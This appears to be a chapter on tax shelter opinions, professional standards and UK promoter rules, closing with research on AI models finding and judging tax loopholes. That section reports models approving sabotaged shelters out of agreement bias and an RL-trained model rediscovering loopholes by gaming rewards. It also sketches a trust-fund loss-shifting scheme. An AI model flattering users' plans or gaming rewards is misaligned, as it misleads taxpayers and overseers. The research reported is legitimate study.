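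A strict confidence requirement would stop clients from challenging an IRS view that their advisers think is probably right, so it needs an exception for disclosed positions. Its greater weakness is that clients can choose their advisers. At KPMG, Rosenthal could not conclude that the BLIPS client was more likely than not the true borrower, while Wiesner and Smith affirmed the opinion. Even if all three were sincere, a client who wanted the opinion needed only the most optimistic adviser. If ten honest experts put a claim's chance of success at anywhere from 20 to 55 percent, a client who asks them all can get a sincere "more likely than not" opinion for a claim that most of them expect to fail.

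## Which professionals' judgment decides what the law allows

A client can shop among sincere experts for a favorable opinion, so one adviser's honest belief is a weak safeguard. Wendel also requires a lawyer's reading of a statute to be plausible to an "interpretive community", the lawyers, judges and officials whose shared practices determine how people read legal texts. The literary critic Stanley Fish introduced the term to explain why readers often agree on what a text means even when its words allow many readings.

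Wendel gives an example from outside tax. In August 2002 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in a memo that mistreating a prisoner amounted to torture only in extremely unusual circumstances. When the memo became public in 2004, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defended this kind of work as routine, but specialists in criminal, constitutional, international and military law overwhelmingly rejected the memo. It discussed the president's wartime powers without mentioning the leading Supreme Court decision on the subject, a 1952 case about the seizure of steel mills. Any specialist could notice this omission, whatever her views on interrogation.

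The Office of Legal Counsel traditionally employs some of the ablest lawyers in government, but its prestige did not guarantee that they would read the law in good faith. Outside specialists could not object to the memo until they could read it, nearly two years after its date.

### Canellos's two tax bars

Peter Canellos, a New York tax lawyer who advised on corporate deals, similarly argued in a 2001 article that experienced practitioners can readily tell a shelter from a real transaction. In an ordinary deal, the parties have a business aim and the tax lawyer looks for the cheapest way to reach it, whereas in a shelter someone starts with the tax result and builds a deal around it. A lawyer who has worked on many mergers is likely to notice a step that does nothing except produce a deduction.

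Canellos also distinguished the tax bar, which handles business deals, from the "tax shelter bar", which designs shelters and writes opinions for them. If he is right, many favourable letters do not show that experts disagree about a shelter, because a small group may have written them, as Brown & Wood allegedly did.

His claim is convincing for deals like Karl Knetsch's savings bonds, but much less convincing for Project Soy, which divided experienced federal judges. The two bars were also not always separate groups, since the experts who doubted BLIPS worked at KPMG alongside those who approved it.

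### The circularity objection

The community whose judgment decides what the law allows is hard to define, because shelter lawyers also have training, respected colleagues and shared views about which arguments an opinion may use. By their norms, a literal reading that creates a $100 million loss can be plausible. If the community includes them, almost every shelter will be plausible to some member. Excluding them for approving abusive shelters requires already knowing which shelters are abusive, and the community's judgment is then not needed to identify them.

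Wendel replies that law exists to settle contested questions so that people who disagree can act together. A group can interpret the law with authority only if it reads the law in a way that preserves this function. Wendel contrasts this approach with the "bad man" stance, named after Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's image, which treats law only as a forecast of sanctions. If every adviser took that stance, tax statutes would settle very little, and the tax people paid would depend on how good their advisers were and how often the IRS checked.

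Judging a group of professionals by its methods avoids circular reasoning when assessing much of the shelter bar. Without first deciding whether a shelter is lawful, an outsider can ask whether a lawyer assumed facts she had reason to doubt, left out the leading cases, or kept her reasoning from anyone who might contest it.

Wendel's argument does not work against a sincere textualist, who cares about the function of law as much as his opponents do but thinks fixed wording serves it better. Judge Eid's dissent in *Liberty Global*, for example, does not make her comparable to tax shelter lawyers. The argument can help identify bad faith, but it gives no basis for choosing between two schools that both read in good faith. When the professional community is divided between those schools, the lawyer should tell her client so.

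Wendel also concedes that elite lawyers may tolerate more than they admit. This is a problem because outsiders learn the community's norms mainly from what its leading members say. In his own account of the energy company Enron, for example, the law firm Vinson & Elkins reviewed Enron transactions that its own lawyers had worked on. It described them as "creative and aggressive", which many lawyers mean as praise, and found only a possible public relations problem. If the norm is whatever respected lawyers will do for a paying client, it will fall whenever their practice does. Wendel's demand for a public, reasoned justification is a better basis for the standard, because lawyers would have to be able to defend their advice openly to colleagues who gain nothing from the deal.

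### What the American tax bar had at stake

In *Sheltering Lawyers* (2006), Rostain observed that American tax lawyers behaved differently in their bar associations than in their offices. From the late 1990s, the associations condemned shelters in reports and in testimony to Congress, and supported wider disclosure and heavier penalties for buyers. They urged the Treasury to make lawyers investigate the facts before writing shelter opinions, which it did in its covered opinion rules. The tax section of the New York State Bar Association even backed penalties that would apply regardless of the taxpayer's good faith. Meanwhile, individual tax lawyers took part in every aspect of the shelter business.

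Rostain thinks the proposals don't fit any of the usual scholarly explanations for a bar association's lobbying: its members' fees, their clients' interests or its public image. The proposals brought no immediate benefit to lawyers or their clients, and they were too substantial to be mere gestures.

She explains them by professional status. Leading tax lawyers drew their authority from their mastery of cases such as *Gregory*, in which judges read the tax code in light of its purposes. Shelters depended on literal readings, so their success made that expertise less valuable. In asking for a stronger role for outside legal advisers, the bar was also defending its members' position as gatekeepers of the tax system.

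The bar's resistance to writing the economic substance doctrine into the tax code fits this explanation well, because a doctrine scattered over decades of case law needs specialists to apply it. But the bar also had a reasonable argument that no simple rule could separate business activity from pure tax planning, and the later litigation over the word "relevant" suggests that this argument had some merit.

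Elite tax lawyers therefore stood to gain if the purposive reading of the tax code prevailed, so their consensus cannot settle how the code should be read. The purposive reading may still be right, and judges, who earned no fees from either side, often reached the same results. Rostain's contrast also does not prove hypocrisy, since the lawyers who testified against shelters may not have been the ones who signed opinions for them.

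### Why reputable firms joined in

Rostain's account also weakens Canellos's distinction between the two bars. Well-established practitioners left their law firms for the large accounting firms, where they could earn more by designing and marketing shelters. Many who stayed avoided designing shelters but were eager to write the opinions.

In *Confidence Games* (2014), a history of the industry, Rostain and the legal ethicist Milton Regan traced this behaviour to the firms' circumstances. Political attacks had weakened the IRS, competition for professional work had become fiercer, complex financial instruments had made shelters harder to detect, and norms against aggressive advice had relaxed.

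Relying on an interpretive community to decide what the law allows becomes a problem as more of its members sell shelters, because a lawyer who asks what her colleagues would accept will get a more permissive answer. Each firm can also cite the others' practices, as KPMG's Gregg Ritchie did in his memo against registering the OPIS shelter.

### Scholars' opinions in Finland

Courts can correct a profession whose standards have declined, but judges also rely on experts. *How Legal Scholars Facilitate Tax Avoidance* (Raitasuo and Ylönen, 2022) examines a Finnish dispute over a shelter set up in 2009. Major advisory firms had designed holding companies that converted senior employees' salaries into capital income, which Finland taxed lightly. Legal scholars supplied written statements on how to interpret the law.

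In Finnish tax disputes, only the taxpayer can commission a statement from a legal scholar. The fee ranges from €10,000 to €50,000, while a law professor earns about €100,000 a year. Scholars sign with their university affiliation and face no official sanction for defending whatever reading of the law the client prefers. Some treat the work as an extension of their research, while others will support any position or let the client's lawyers revise the text.

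A scholar who disagrees with the client is paid only for the initial research, and the court never learns that anyone asked her. If a taxpayer approaches four professors and two agree with him, the judge will see two professors in his favour and none against, even if all four were honest.

Raitasuo and Ylönen also warn that what scholars write for clients may influence their later academic work, which judges rely on as neutral guidance. They infer from this dispute that scholars probably sell their expertise in the same way elsewhere, but one case, chosen partly for its importance, is weak evidence of how often that happens. Their point about selection is stronger because it follows from the rules on who may commission a statement and who decides whether to submit it.

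### British barristers and the Purity scheme

In the UK, promoters often seek an opinion from a barrister, a specialist in advocacy and legal advice, preferably one with the senior rank of King's Counsel (KC). *Rogue barristers are enabling a billion pound tax fraud* (January 2026), from tax lawyer Dan Neidle's think tank Tax Policy Associates, describes a scheme run by a company called Purity.

Purity employed about 700 temporary workers and supplied them to businesses through recruitment agencies. It paid a tenth of them normally. The others received the minimum wage as salary and the rest of their pay as a "loan", which Purity treated as tax-free. This saved about £30,000 in tax per worker per year, and Purity kept roughly half. In theory, an investment fund in Dubai would grow until it could repay the loans. Tax Policy Associates calculated that even if Purity had invested its entire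 profit of around £12 million, the fund would have needed to earn 9 percent a year for 15 years to cover the £45 million lent. In May 2025, Purity's liquidation papers showed assets of £195,000 and a debt of about £26 million to HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority.

According to a High Court judgment of December 2025, the same KC appears to have advised both Purity and an earlier company that ran the scheme. Tax Policy Associates has not seen the opinion and does not know who wrote it. It bases its criticism on opinions for similar schemes. The writers of those opinions assumed the loans were genuine, ignored the courts' purposive approach to tax statutes, and left out anti-avoidance rules that might apply.

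The workers never see these opinions. Promoters use them to defend themselves, because a prosecutor must prove dishonesty and a promoter can say he relied on a KC. A British promoter may therefore want an opinion to avoid prison, whereas an American shelter buyer wanted one to avoid a financial penalty.

None of the specialists Tax Policy Associates consulted thought the scheme could work, and one senior tax KC called it "incompetent and impossible". The think tank chose the specialists, but their reasoning is easy to check. The workers could choose whether to take part of their pay as a loan, and money that an employee is entitled to as earnings remains taxable even if the employee chooses to receive it in another form. This supports Canellos, but only for an easy case, because the scheme did not depend on a loophole.

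A footnote in the same report raises a more serious problem for the appeal to respectable opinion. In the 1990s, many or even most leading tax barristers had lucrative practices advising on avoidance schemes. From the early 2000s, new legislation and a change in judges' approach made the schemes much less likely to succeed, and after the financial crisis the market almost disappeared. Most barristers moved on, but a small number, now fewer than a dozen, kept writing opinions. On this account, leading barristers changed their practice largely because the schemes stopped working, which closely fits Wendel's concession about elite lawyers. Someone who asked leading barristers in 1995 what the law allowed might have got an answer that their successors now condemn.

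The size of the loss is uncertain. Tax Policy Associates estimates it at about £1 billion a year, assuming that each of the roughly 50 schemes HMRC adds to its public list each year costs as much as Purity. An opposition MP, citing HMRC, told a parliamentary committee that marketed schemes sold to individuals cost about £500 million. The think tank suspects that official statistics count some of the loss under small businesses instead.

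### How the Bar responded

Tax Policy Associates then asked the profession for its views and published the replies in *Tax barristers and fraud* (2026). The Bar Standards Board, which disciplines barristers, said it was considering further guidance. The Bar Council, the professional body, said that a barrister who helped a scheme she knew would fail would already be breaching her duties. The Revenue Bar Association, which represents tax barristers, also condemned advice given recklessly.

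Tax Policy Associates, a think tank, contacted eleven sets of chambers, and four eventually sent statements condemning false opinions. One of the four, Old Square Tax Chambers, had first declined to comment, and later pointed out that the question concerned unnamed barristers. Tax Policy Associates concluded that most of the tax bar was in denial. Silence is weak evidence for that, because a chambers may reasonably refuse to discuss unnamed people. Better evidence comes from tax barristers who told the think tank that clients they turned away often went to one of the KCs it was criticising.

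Nearly all the respondents condemned dishonesty or recklessness. They did not say what should happen to a barrister who sincerely holds a view that almost no colleague shares. The Revenue Bar Association and Bar Council's *Response to HMRC consultation document published on 26 March 2025* had argued that criminal charges would be wrong where a promoter honestly believed in a scheme, even if the analysis later proved incorrect. It suggested that a promoter without honest belief should expect prosecution, especially without recent, independent and comprehensive legal advice. That approach would protect honest mistakes but also keep legal opinions valuable to promoters.

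Tax Policy Associates thinks some KCs combine bad incentives with a conviction that the courts keep getting the law wrong. Such a barrister could pass a test of honesty but would not meet Wendel's requirement that a reading be plausible to others in the profession, because her sincerity does not persuade anyone else. A criminal court has good reason to demand less of her than Wendel does.

### The UK's 2026 measures against promoters

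The government chose a stricter approach for promoters. The *Finance Act 2026*, which became law on 18 March 2026 (UK Parliament, *Royal Assent*, 2026), bans the promotion of avoidance schemes that have no realistic prospect of success (HMRC, *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance schemes*, 2025). HMRC can also order banks, insurers and social media companies to stop serving promoters who break the rules.

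The Chartered Institute of Taxation, a professional body for tax advisers, said in its evidence on the Bill that breaking the ban carried a maximum financial penalty of £1 million plus £5,000 for each participant, and up to two years in prison. For a scheme with about 630 workers on loans, as at Purity, the financial penalty could reach roughly £4.2 million. Purity paid its shareholders £9 million in fees, so the fine alone would have left the scheme profitable.

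The Bill did not require proof that the promoter knew the scheme would fail. An earlier draft had allowed a defence of reasonable excuse, and Tax Policy Associates feared that promoters would use KC opinions to support it. The government removed the defence before presenting the Bill, which makes an opinion much less useful to a promoter as protection. The Chartered Institute of Taxation objected that an innocent error could become a crime and that advisers might stop advising where the law was unclear. ICAEW, which represents accountants, proposed in *Finance (No.2) Bill 2025-26 clauses 156-162* (2026) that the ban cover only schemes likely to harm their participants.

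In the committee debate recorded in Hansard's *Finance (No. 2) Bill (Sixth sitting)* (2026), the minister Lucy Rigby said the measures were not aimed at reputable advisers who made genuine mistakes. Her assurance would matter less if the limits of the ban were clear. The Chartered Institute of Taxation suggested using the test courts apply when they dismiss hopeless civil claims, which is whether the prospect of success is realistic or fanciful. Even with that test, the ban would set a much lower standard than entitlement, because a scheme could have a realistic chance of success and still probably fail.

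The new rules also address lawyers who help promoters. HMRC has already named a practising barrister as a promoter for the first time. Legal Futures' *Practising barrister named a tax avoidance promoter in HMRC first* reports that HMRC considered that he had designed four schemes and created their contract templates. Legal professional privilege, which keeps a client's communications with his lawyer confidential, limited what the barrister could say in reply. The 2026 measures widen HMRC's power to publish lawyers' details. They also let a lawyer who was not involved in promotion make a formal declaration if privilege prevents her from explaining herself, with penalties for a false one. Since 1 April 2026, HMRC has also had stronger powers against advisers who intentionally facilitate tax losses, according to Tax Adviser's *Sanctionable conduct*.

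Privilege makes it difficult for other professionals to judge an opinion, since the promoter can advertise the KC's conclusion and keep the reasoning secret. Tax Policy Associates wants HMRC to seek these opinions under an existing exception to privilege for wrongdoing and to report improper advice to the Bar Standards Board. Removing privilege more generally would be harder to justify. The Revenue Bar Association and Bar Council warned that weakening it could make independent advice harder to get, including for people deciding whether to join a scheme.

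The Bill also gave HMRC a large say in deciding what the law allows. A prosecutor would have to convince a court that a scheme had no realistic prospect of success, but HMRC could impose the financial penalty itself. The promoter had 30 days to make representations to HMRC and no right of appeal to the tax tribunal. HMRC has expertise, but it also collects the tax, so its judgment is no more disinterested than a promoter's. The Chartered Institute of Taxation asked for a right of appeal, which would give the final decision to judges with no financial interest in the scheme.

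## How well AI systems find and judge tax loopholes

Barristers, scholars and tax officials often have money at stake when they say what the law allows. A large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, collects no fee from either side and can work through far more tax law than any person. In principle, it could find loopholes that nobody has noticed and give a neutral opinion on whether they work. In experiments, models from 2024 and 2025 sometimes found such loopholes, but their opinions were unreliable and leaned towards approval.

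### Searching for combinations of rules

*Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposed using AI to search for tax loopholes. It counted about 1.7 million words in the tax code, 11.4 million in the Treasury regulations and more than 51,000 decided federal tax cases. Many loopholes arise only when two or more of these texts interact, so a lawyer who knows each rule well can still miss them.

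In one example, the IRS ruled in 1974 that when a company exchanged its own shares for shares in a second company, its basis in the new shares was zero. A low basis normally hurts a taxpayer, but it could help under another provision, which taxed an American parent when its foreign subsidiary acquired American property and measured the taxable amount by the subsidiary's basis in that property. The accounting firm PwC therefore had clients' foreign subsidiaries put cash and their own shares into a new American company in return for that company's shares. If the subsidiary's basis in those shares was zero, the parent owed no tax on bringing the cash home. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006.

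If there are 100,000 legal authorities, checking a new rule against each takes 100,000 comparisons, while checking every existing pair takes about 5 billion. Some shelters combine more than two authorities, and searching for those takes even more. Blair-Stanek and colleagues wanted Congress, judges and the IRS to check each new rule against existing authorities before it took effect. In 1997, Congress could have learned from such a check that a Roth retirement account might own a DISC, the combination a court later upheld in *Summa Holdings*. The researchers preferred false alarms to missed loopholes, because tax lawyers are good at dismissing bad ideas but poor at foreseeing new ones.

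### How models judged 36 known shelters

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme later built a dataset of 36 past strategies, also called Shelter Check, to test whether language models could do this work (*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, 2025). They took 29 from the IRS's list of tax avoidance transactions, four from court decisions, two from well-known drafting flaws in the 2017 tax law, and one from an IRS news release. Public sources leave out the details a taxpayer would need, so a tax lawyer had to reconstruct each strategy, which took at least nine hours.

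Each entry contains the relevant parts of the legal texts behind the strategy, the background facts, the taxpayer's goals, the steps of the transaction and a numbered legal analysis. In the first entry, a foreigner owns an asset worth $20 with a basis of $100. The goal is for an American to report the foreigner's $80 loss. The foreigner puts the asset into a trust, which keeps the $100 basis, and a later step gives the American the power to take over part of the trust.

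For each strategy, the lawyer also wrote one replacement step that makes the strategy fail. In the first entry, the replacement step gives the power over the trust to the foreigner instead, so the loss never reaches the American.

The researchers asked the models two versions of each question. One asked whether a claim was potentially viable, "even if it is not necessarily correct", which they meant to match the "reasonable basis" confidence level. The other asked whether the claim was correct. Many shelters would pass the first test but lose in court.

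The main results, each out of 36, come from prompts that left out the lawyer's analysis.

| Model | Real strategies called viable | Real strategies called correct | Sabotaged strategies called viable | Sabotaged strategies called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) | 35 | 26 | 12 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 35 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 34 | 31 | 14 | 0 |
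| Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 36 | 26 | 31 | 11 |

Claude accepted more than half of the sabotaged strategies, none of which a tax lawyer would have called viable. Blair-Stanek and colleagues call this agreement bias, a model's tendency to confirm that whatever the user has described will work. While preparing the test, they saw models assume unstated facts that would make a strategy work. KPMG's letters had a similar defect because they relied on the assumption that BLIPS clients expected a profit.

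The wording of the question may explain some of these errors. Asking whether a strategy is "potentially viable" encourages a yes, and the Treasury's definition of a reasonable basis is stricter because it excludes claims that are merely arguable. But the sabotaged strategies were not even arguable, and o3 rejected eight of them. Claude's total suggests that a more agreeable model would accept those eight.

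The zeros in the last column result from how the researchers wrote the questions, so they don't measure an error rate. At first the models strongly tended not to conclude that a strategy had failed. The researchers then rewrote the sabotaged steps, ruling out one unwarranted assumption after another, and stopped when o3, Claude and Gemini no longer called any of them correct. They did not tune the questions to Llama, so its 11 errors are a real result, though the rewriting had probably made the questions easier. The counts of 12, 20 and 14 "viable" answers are also real results, because the researchers ignored those answers while rewriting. The first drafts would probably have produced higher counts.

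The researchers also revised the legal analysis in response to the models' objections, so the final ratings don't measure the models' accuracy. By the end, o3 and Claude each rated all 193 steps viable, and Gemini rated 185 viable. Some of Gemini's remaining objections were plainly wrong. For example, it overlooked the rule that an American company owes no tax on dividends from an American subsidiary it wholly owns.

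Even for the real strategies, "correct" may have been the wrong answer. The IRS regards most of them as tax avoidance, and the prompts contained the texts that each shelter relied on but not necessarily those that would defeat it. Gemini judged 31 of the 36 correct, which could mean that it followed the legal reasoning well or that it read the law as literally as a promoter would.

Agreement bias matters most when good ideas are rare. Suppose a program generates 1,000 strategies, and ten have a serious legal argument behind them. At the rates in the table, o3 would approve nearly all of the ten and about 330 of the others, leaving a lawyer about 340 strategies to review. Claude would leave about 560. The figure of ten is invented, and ordinary bad ideas may be easier to reject than carefully sabotaged ones. A tax agency could still review that many strategies, but a taxpayer who acted on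 the model's approval alone would almost always be relying on one that does not work.

### Writing shelters from scratch

The researchers also tested whether models could construct strategies. In one task, they removed one step from a known strategy and asked the models to replace it. Even the best models reproduced the missing step only slightly more than half the time.

A harder task required models to devise a complete strategy from only the legal texts, the background and the goals. Two older models, o1-preview from September 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, attempted it, and a tax expert graded the 72 answers from 0 to 3. A grade of 3 meant that the strategy worked legally under the authorities supplied, met the goals and respected basic commercial reality, even if it differed completely from the known shelter. A grade of 0 meant that even substantial changes could not make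 the strategy work.

o1-preview earned a 3 on 11 of its 36 answers and averaged 1.47. Most of its answers either worked fully or had no chance of working. Claude earned a 3 on seven answers and averaged 1.23. Both models had probably seen public descriptions of these shelters in training, but they would have scored much higher if they had memorised the details.

These results show more about how well models combine given provisions into a tax shelter than about how well they find those provisions. Each prompt supplied the few provisions that a past promoter had already found worth combining. A model searching the whole tax code would have billions of possible pairs to consider, and the paper does not measure how well it would do.

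The researchers then had newer models grade some of these strategies with the same rubric. They compared the results with the expert's grades using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two graders rank everything in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.48 for both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4. A perfect match was never likely, because the expert's grades involved debatable judgments. Claude never gave a 0, the lowest grade, so its grades could not screen out hopeless ideas. It also graded half the strategies more generously than the expert did.

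### The trust fund strategy

One of o1-preview's top-graded answers appeared to be new. It uses a common trust fund, in which a bank pools money from several participants. The fund's gains and losses pass to the participants in proportion to their shares. The fund takes two offsetting positions, so one gains whatever the other loses.

Suppose each position moves by 100 and the taxpayer starts with 90 percent of the fund. These figures are invented.

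| Event | Taxpayer's gain or loss for tax | Other participants' gain or loss for tax |
|---|---|---|
| Fund closes the losing position | −90 | −10 |
| Others add money, and the taxpayer's share falls to 10 percent | 0 | 0 |
| Fund closes the winning position | +10 | +90 |
| Total | −80 | +80 |

Apart from costs, the fund breaks even. The taxpayer reports a loss of 80, and the other participants report the matching gain. Congress had restricted losses from paired positions of this kind, but the strategy avoids the restriction because the fund closes both positions in the same tax year. In practice, the other participants would accept a taxable gain they have not really earned only if they paid little tax or received a fee, which would make them what Wendel calls accommodation parties.

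Blair-Stanek and colleagues used "novel" to mean that they had found no earlier description of the idea in court decisions, IRS documents or other sources. A tax planner may still have used it privately. The researchers also could not rule out that o1-preview had learned it from a confidential document in its training data, though they thought this unlikely. The prompt was based on an older shelter that also used common trust funds and offsetting positions, so the model rearranged elements the researchers had given it.

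The strategy earned a 3 because it worked on the legal texts in the prompt, so "working" had a narrow meaning too. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) described the strategy in *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, an article for tax professionals, as fundamentally different from the shelter in a 2003 IRS notice, but also as "probably a loser in court". They added that taxpayers would probably have to report it to the IRS.

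The economic substance doctrine is one likely reason the strategy would lose. The two positions cancel out, so the taxpayer's economic position does not change, and his only purpose is tax. His best argument would be that the doctrine is not relevant. But the Tenth Circuit's majority in *Liberty Global* would ask whether Congress intended the benefit, and the restrictions on paired positions strongly suggest that it did not.

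The taxpayer would have a better argument under Judge Eid's narrower test, because he could say that the law lets owners choose when to sell. But he might well fail her test too, because he has lost only the fees, whereas the bank in *Cottage Savings* had a real loss. An adviser who applied the entitlement standard could not honestly tell him that the law gives him a deduction of 80.

### Turning law into code

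A language model may accept a bad legal argument because it sounds plausible. Researchers can avoid that problem by translating the rules into computer code and calculating the tax directly. Engineers check software in a similar way. Microsoft, for example, used a model checker to catch faults in device drivers before releasing them. The law professor Scott Shapiro discussed this comparison in *Posting Through the Singularity* (2026) and argued that machines that apply rules more strictly than the people who wrote them could find loopholes before lawyers do.

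*Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) simulated a multinational company that owned a patent and aimed to earn money from it in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland. At each step, the company could create a subsidiary, license the patent or transfer it. Code based on about a dozen legal sources determined which steps were allowed and how each country taxed the result. A search program tried many sequences of steps and calculated the profit after tax.

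The comparison covered only the structures that served customers in all four countries. These did the same business, so under a neutral tax system they would all keep about the same profit, but their profits fell into distinct groups, some far higher than others. The most profitable group relied on two Dutch provisions dealing with low-tax places such as Bermuda. Its structures applied each provision about 2.9 times on average, compared with at most 0.6 times in the other groups.

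A second program, which learns rules from examples, looked for what the most profitable structures had in common. It found that an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which then licensed it to the other companies. This is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

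The comparison resembles the first part of the economic substance test because it looks for tax differences between structures that do the same business. It cannot show whether the legislature intended a difference, so companies that used an intended tax credit would also stand out.

The study recovered a famous scheme, but its authors had chosen the countries, possible steps and laws that made the scheme possible. To find an unknown scheme, they would have to encode much more law, and they report that language models were not yet good enough at translating law into code. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a known inconsistency in the tax code. The model found it with only one of three styles of prompt, and struggled unless an expert guided it towards the problem. The study likewise concluded that language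 models can help to write the rules as code, but that reliable detection requires a formal logic program.

### A planner against an auditor

In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Bhattacharya (2025) set two language models against each other. One, the planner, proposed transactions that would reduce both tax and suspicion. The other, the auditor, wrote patterns for detecting avoidance. Each adapted to the other over many rounds. The thesis focused on one known shelter, the Installment Bogus Optional Basis scheme (iBOB), which inflates an asset's basis on paper.

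The planner consistently found iBOB transactions, including variants more effective than those already known. The auditor responded with more precise patterns, the planner changed its transactions again, and the advantage alternated between avoidance and enforcement.

These variants were "more effective" in a simulation where the planner's goal did not include having a good legal claim. The planner could do well by proposing a transaction that the auditor failed to notice, like a taxpayer who plays the audit lottery. The method may help a tax agency anticipate how avoiders will react to new audit rules, but it is of little use for determining what taxpayers are legally entitled to.

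### Results from 2026

All the Shelter Check scores come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only five of the 36 strategies, partly to keep the others out of future models' training data. They share the full set only with the IRS and researchers who want to fight tax abuse. Newer models would probably construct more working strategies. It is less clear whether they would also reject more broken ones, although the three reasoning models did much better at this than Llama.

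*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, June 2026) offers some evidence of how well AI systems find loopholes. The study reconstructed 32 real sets of rules, one of them on multinational taxation, without the amendments that had later closed known loopholes. It then trained a model by reinforcement learning, giving it points for doing well under each set of rules without ever telling it to look for loopholes. The model rediscovered the loopholes behind 61 percent of the amendments overall and 80 percent in the tax setting. Across all the settings, 91 percent of its strategies matched a known loophole.

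The training contributed less than these figures suggest. The researchers recovered 54 percent of the loopholes just by collecting many answers from the untrained model. The loopholes were also public knowledge, so they may already have been in the model's training data. But when asked to criticise its own strategies, the model flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes. Models often refused a direct request to find loopholes, but almost never refused when asked for the highest score. The study used fairly small models that anyone can download, so it does not show how the leading commercial systems of 2026 would behave.

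Models have also become good at routine tax calculations when the facts are consistent. In September 2026, *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested six models on 91 short cases. Four came within 10 percent of the correct tax in 89 to 97 percent of cases. The other two, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered without reasoning step by step and did so in 30 and 18 percent of cases, respectively.

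The researchers then inserted contradictions, for example by stating that a couple filed both jointly and separately. The four accurate models ignored the conflict and returned the original answer without warning 63 to 76 percent of the time. When asked to check the facts instead of calculating the tax, the same models caught 75 to 83 percent of the contradictions.

BLIPS also depended on a contradiction: it was described as a seven-year investment, but all the clients left within months. If an adviser asked a model only to calculate the loss, the model might well miss this, even if it could find the problem when asked to check the facts. The contradictions in the experiment were much cruder than those in a real opinion letter, so the detection rate would probably be lower in practice. Still, the result suggests that advisers could avoid some of these errors by asking the model to check the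 facts.

In *AIs Hacking the Law* (November 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes German researchers who used language models to search the entire German legal system for vulnerabilities. They found a substantial number that, as far as they know, nobody had recorded before. They published only those that they thought people could exploit without serious harm.

The same researchers acknowledge that courts block most exploits through interpretation. A German judge might respond to many of these exploits as the Supreme Court responded to Evelyn Gregory, by holding that the statute does not cover what the taxpayer did. Each one is therefore a gap in the wording, and a client is entitled to the result only if a court reading the statute in good faith would uphold it.

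## What the entitlement standard requires of AI tax advisers

A taxpayer has a right to any benefit the law gives him, whether his lawyer, his accountant or a computer program noticed it. An exporter in the Sixth Circuit whose retirement account owns a DISC has the same right to the tax saving even if the idea came from a chatbot. By this argument, an AI system may point out any loophole that is a true entitlement, and may do so for everyone who asks.

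Fairness also supports the argument, because wealthy clients already pay people to find such benefits. Soled and Galler observe in *Tax Advice and AI* that taxpayers once had to choose between expensive professional advice and their own research, whereas AI offers guidance at little or no cost. A shop owner who learns of a deduction she had missed still pays all the tax she legally owes.

But the argument depends on someone having already separated the entitlements from the mistakes, and it covers only one client at a time. It also leaves out the restraints that used to limit human advisers.

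### Why mass search turns up mostly bad strategies

Suppose an AI system generates 1,000 tax strategies, of which ten are sound. A checking program approves 90 percent of the sound strategies and a third of the unsound ones, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 labeled sabotaged shelters viable. The program approves nine sound strategies and 330 unsound ones, so fewer than 3 percent of those it approves are sound.

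A taxpayer who chose the approved strategy with the largest saving might do even worse than one who chose at random. The law limits how much a sound strategy can save, but a program that misapplies a basis rule can report a loss of any size. Ranking strategies by tax saved therefore tends to put the worst mistakes at the top.

A better checker changes the result, but it has to be much better.

| Share of unsound strategies approved | Unsound strategies left | Sound strategies left | Chance that an approved strategy is sound |
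|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 330 | 9 | 3% |
| 10% | 99 | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 9 | 90% |

Repeating the check helps only if each check makes different mistakes. If the original checker's errors were independent, five checks in a row would leave about six sound strategies and four unsound ones. But a model that misreads a provision once will probably misread it again, and another model trained on similar texts may share the error. A better generator would also help. If 100 of the 1,000 strategies were sound, the original checker would pass 390, of which 90 would be sound. All these figures are invented.

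The nine sound strategies are still entitlements, so the calculation is no reason to hide them from clients. But the checker's approval deserves less confidence when a strategy comes from the mass search. Suppose a taxpayer asks the same checker about a deduction from her ordinary business, and half of all such claims are sound. Approval raises the chance that her claim is sound to 73 percent, which practitioners would call a "should" opinion. For a strategy from the mass search, the same approval leaves the chance below 3 percent, too low even for "not frivolous". An adviser who ignores how a strategy was found will therefore overstate its strength, even if the legal analysis looks respectable.

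Tax lawyers could review the survivors, but Blair-Stanek and colleagues report that many of these specialists charge more than $1,000 an hour. If each of the 339 survivors took nine hours, the minimum for a strategy in their dataset, the review would cost about $3 million, or roughly $340,000 for each sound strategy. A large accounting firm could recover that cost by selling each strategy to several clients, but the provider of a free chatbot could not, so its users would be more likely to receive strategies that no expert had checked.

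### When one system advises millions

Wendel's account of law also supports a free-riding objection to gaming badly drafted tax rules. A taxpayer who does this costs the public little as long as most people do not. He benefits from their restraint, so his adviser should ask whether she could accept every adviser helping clients do this. Wendel quotes the legal scholar Robert Gordon, who warned that the legal order would collapse "if people routinely start running red lights when they think no cop is watching".

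A human adviser with a few hundred clients can treat universal use of a tax strategy as hypothetical, but the provider of a popular chatbot has to expect something close to it. Suppose a gap in the code saves an eligible household $3,000 a year. An accountant who tells 200 eligible clients about it costs the Treasury $600,000 a year, while a chatbot that tells two million households costs it $6 billion. That is about half the low end of the official estimate of average annual revenue lost to corporate shelters in the 1990s.

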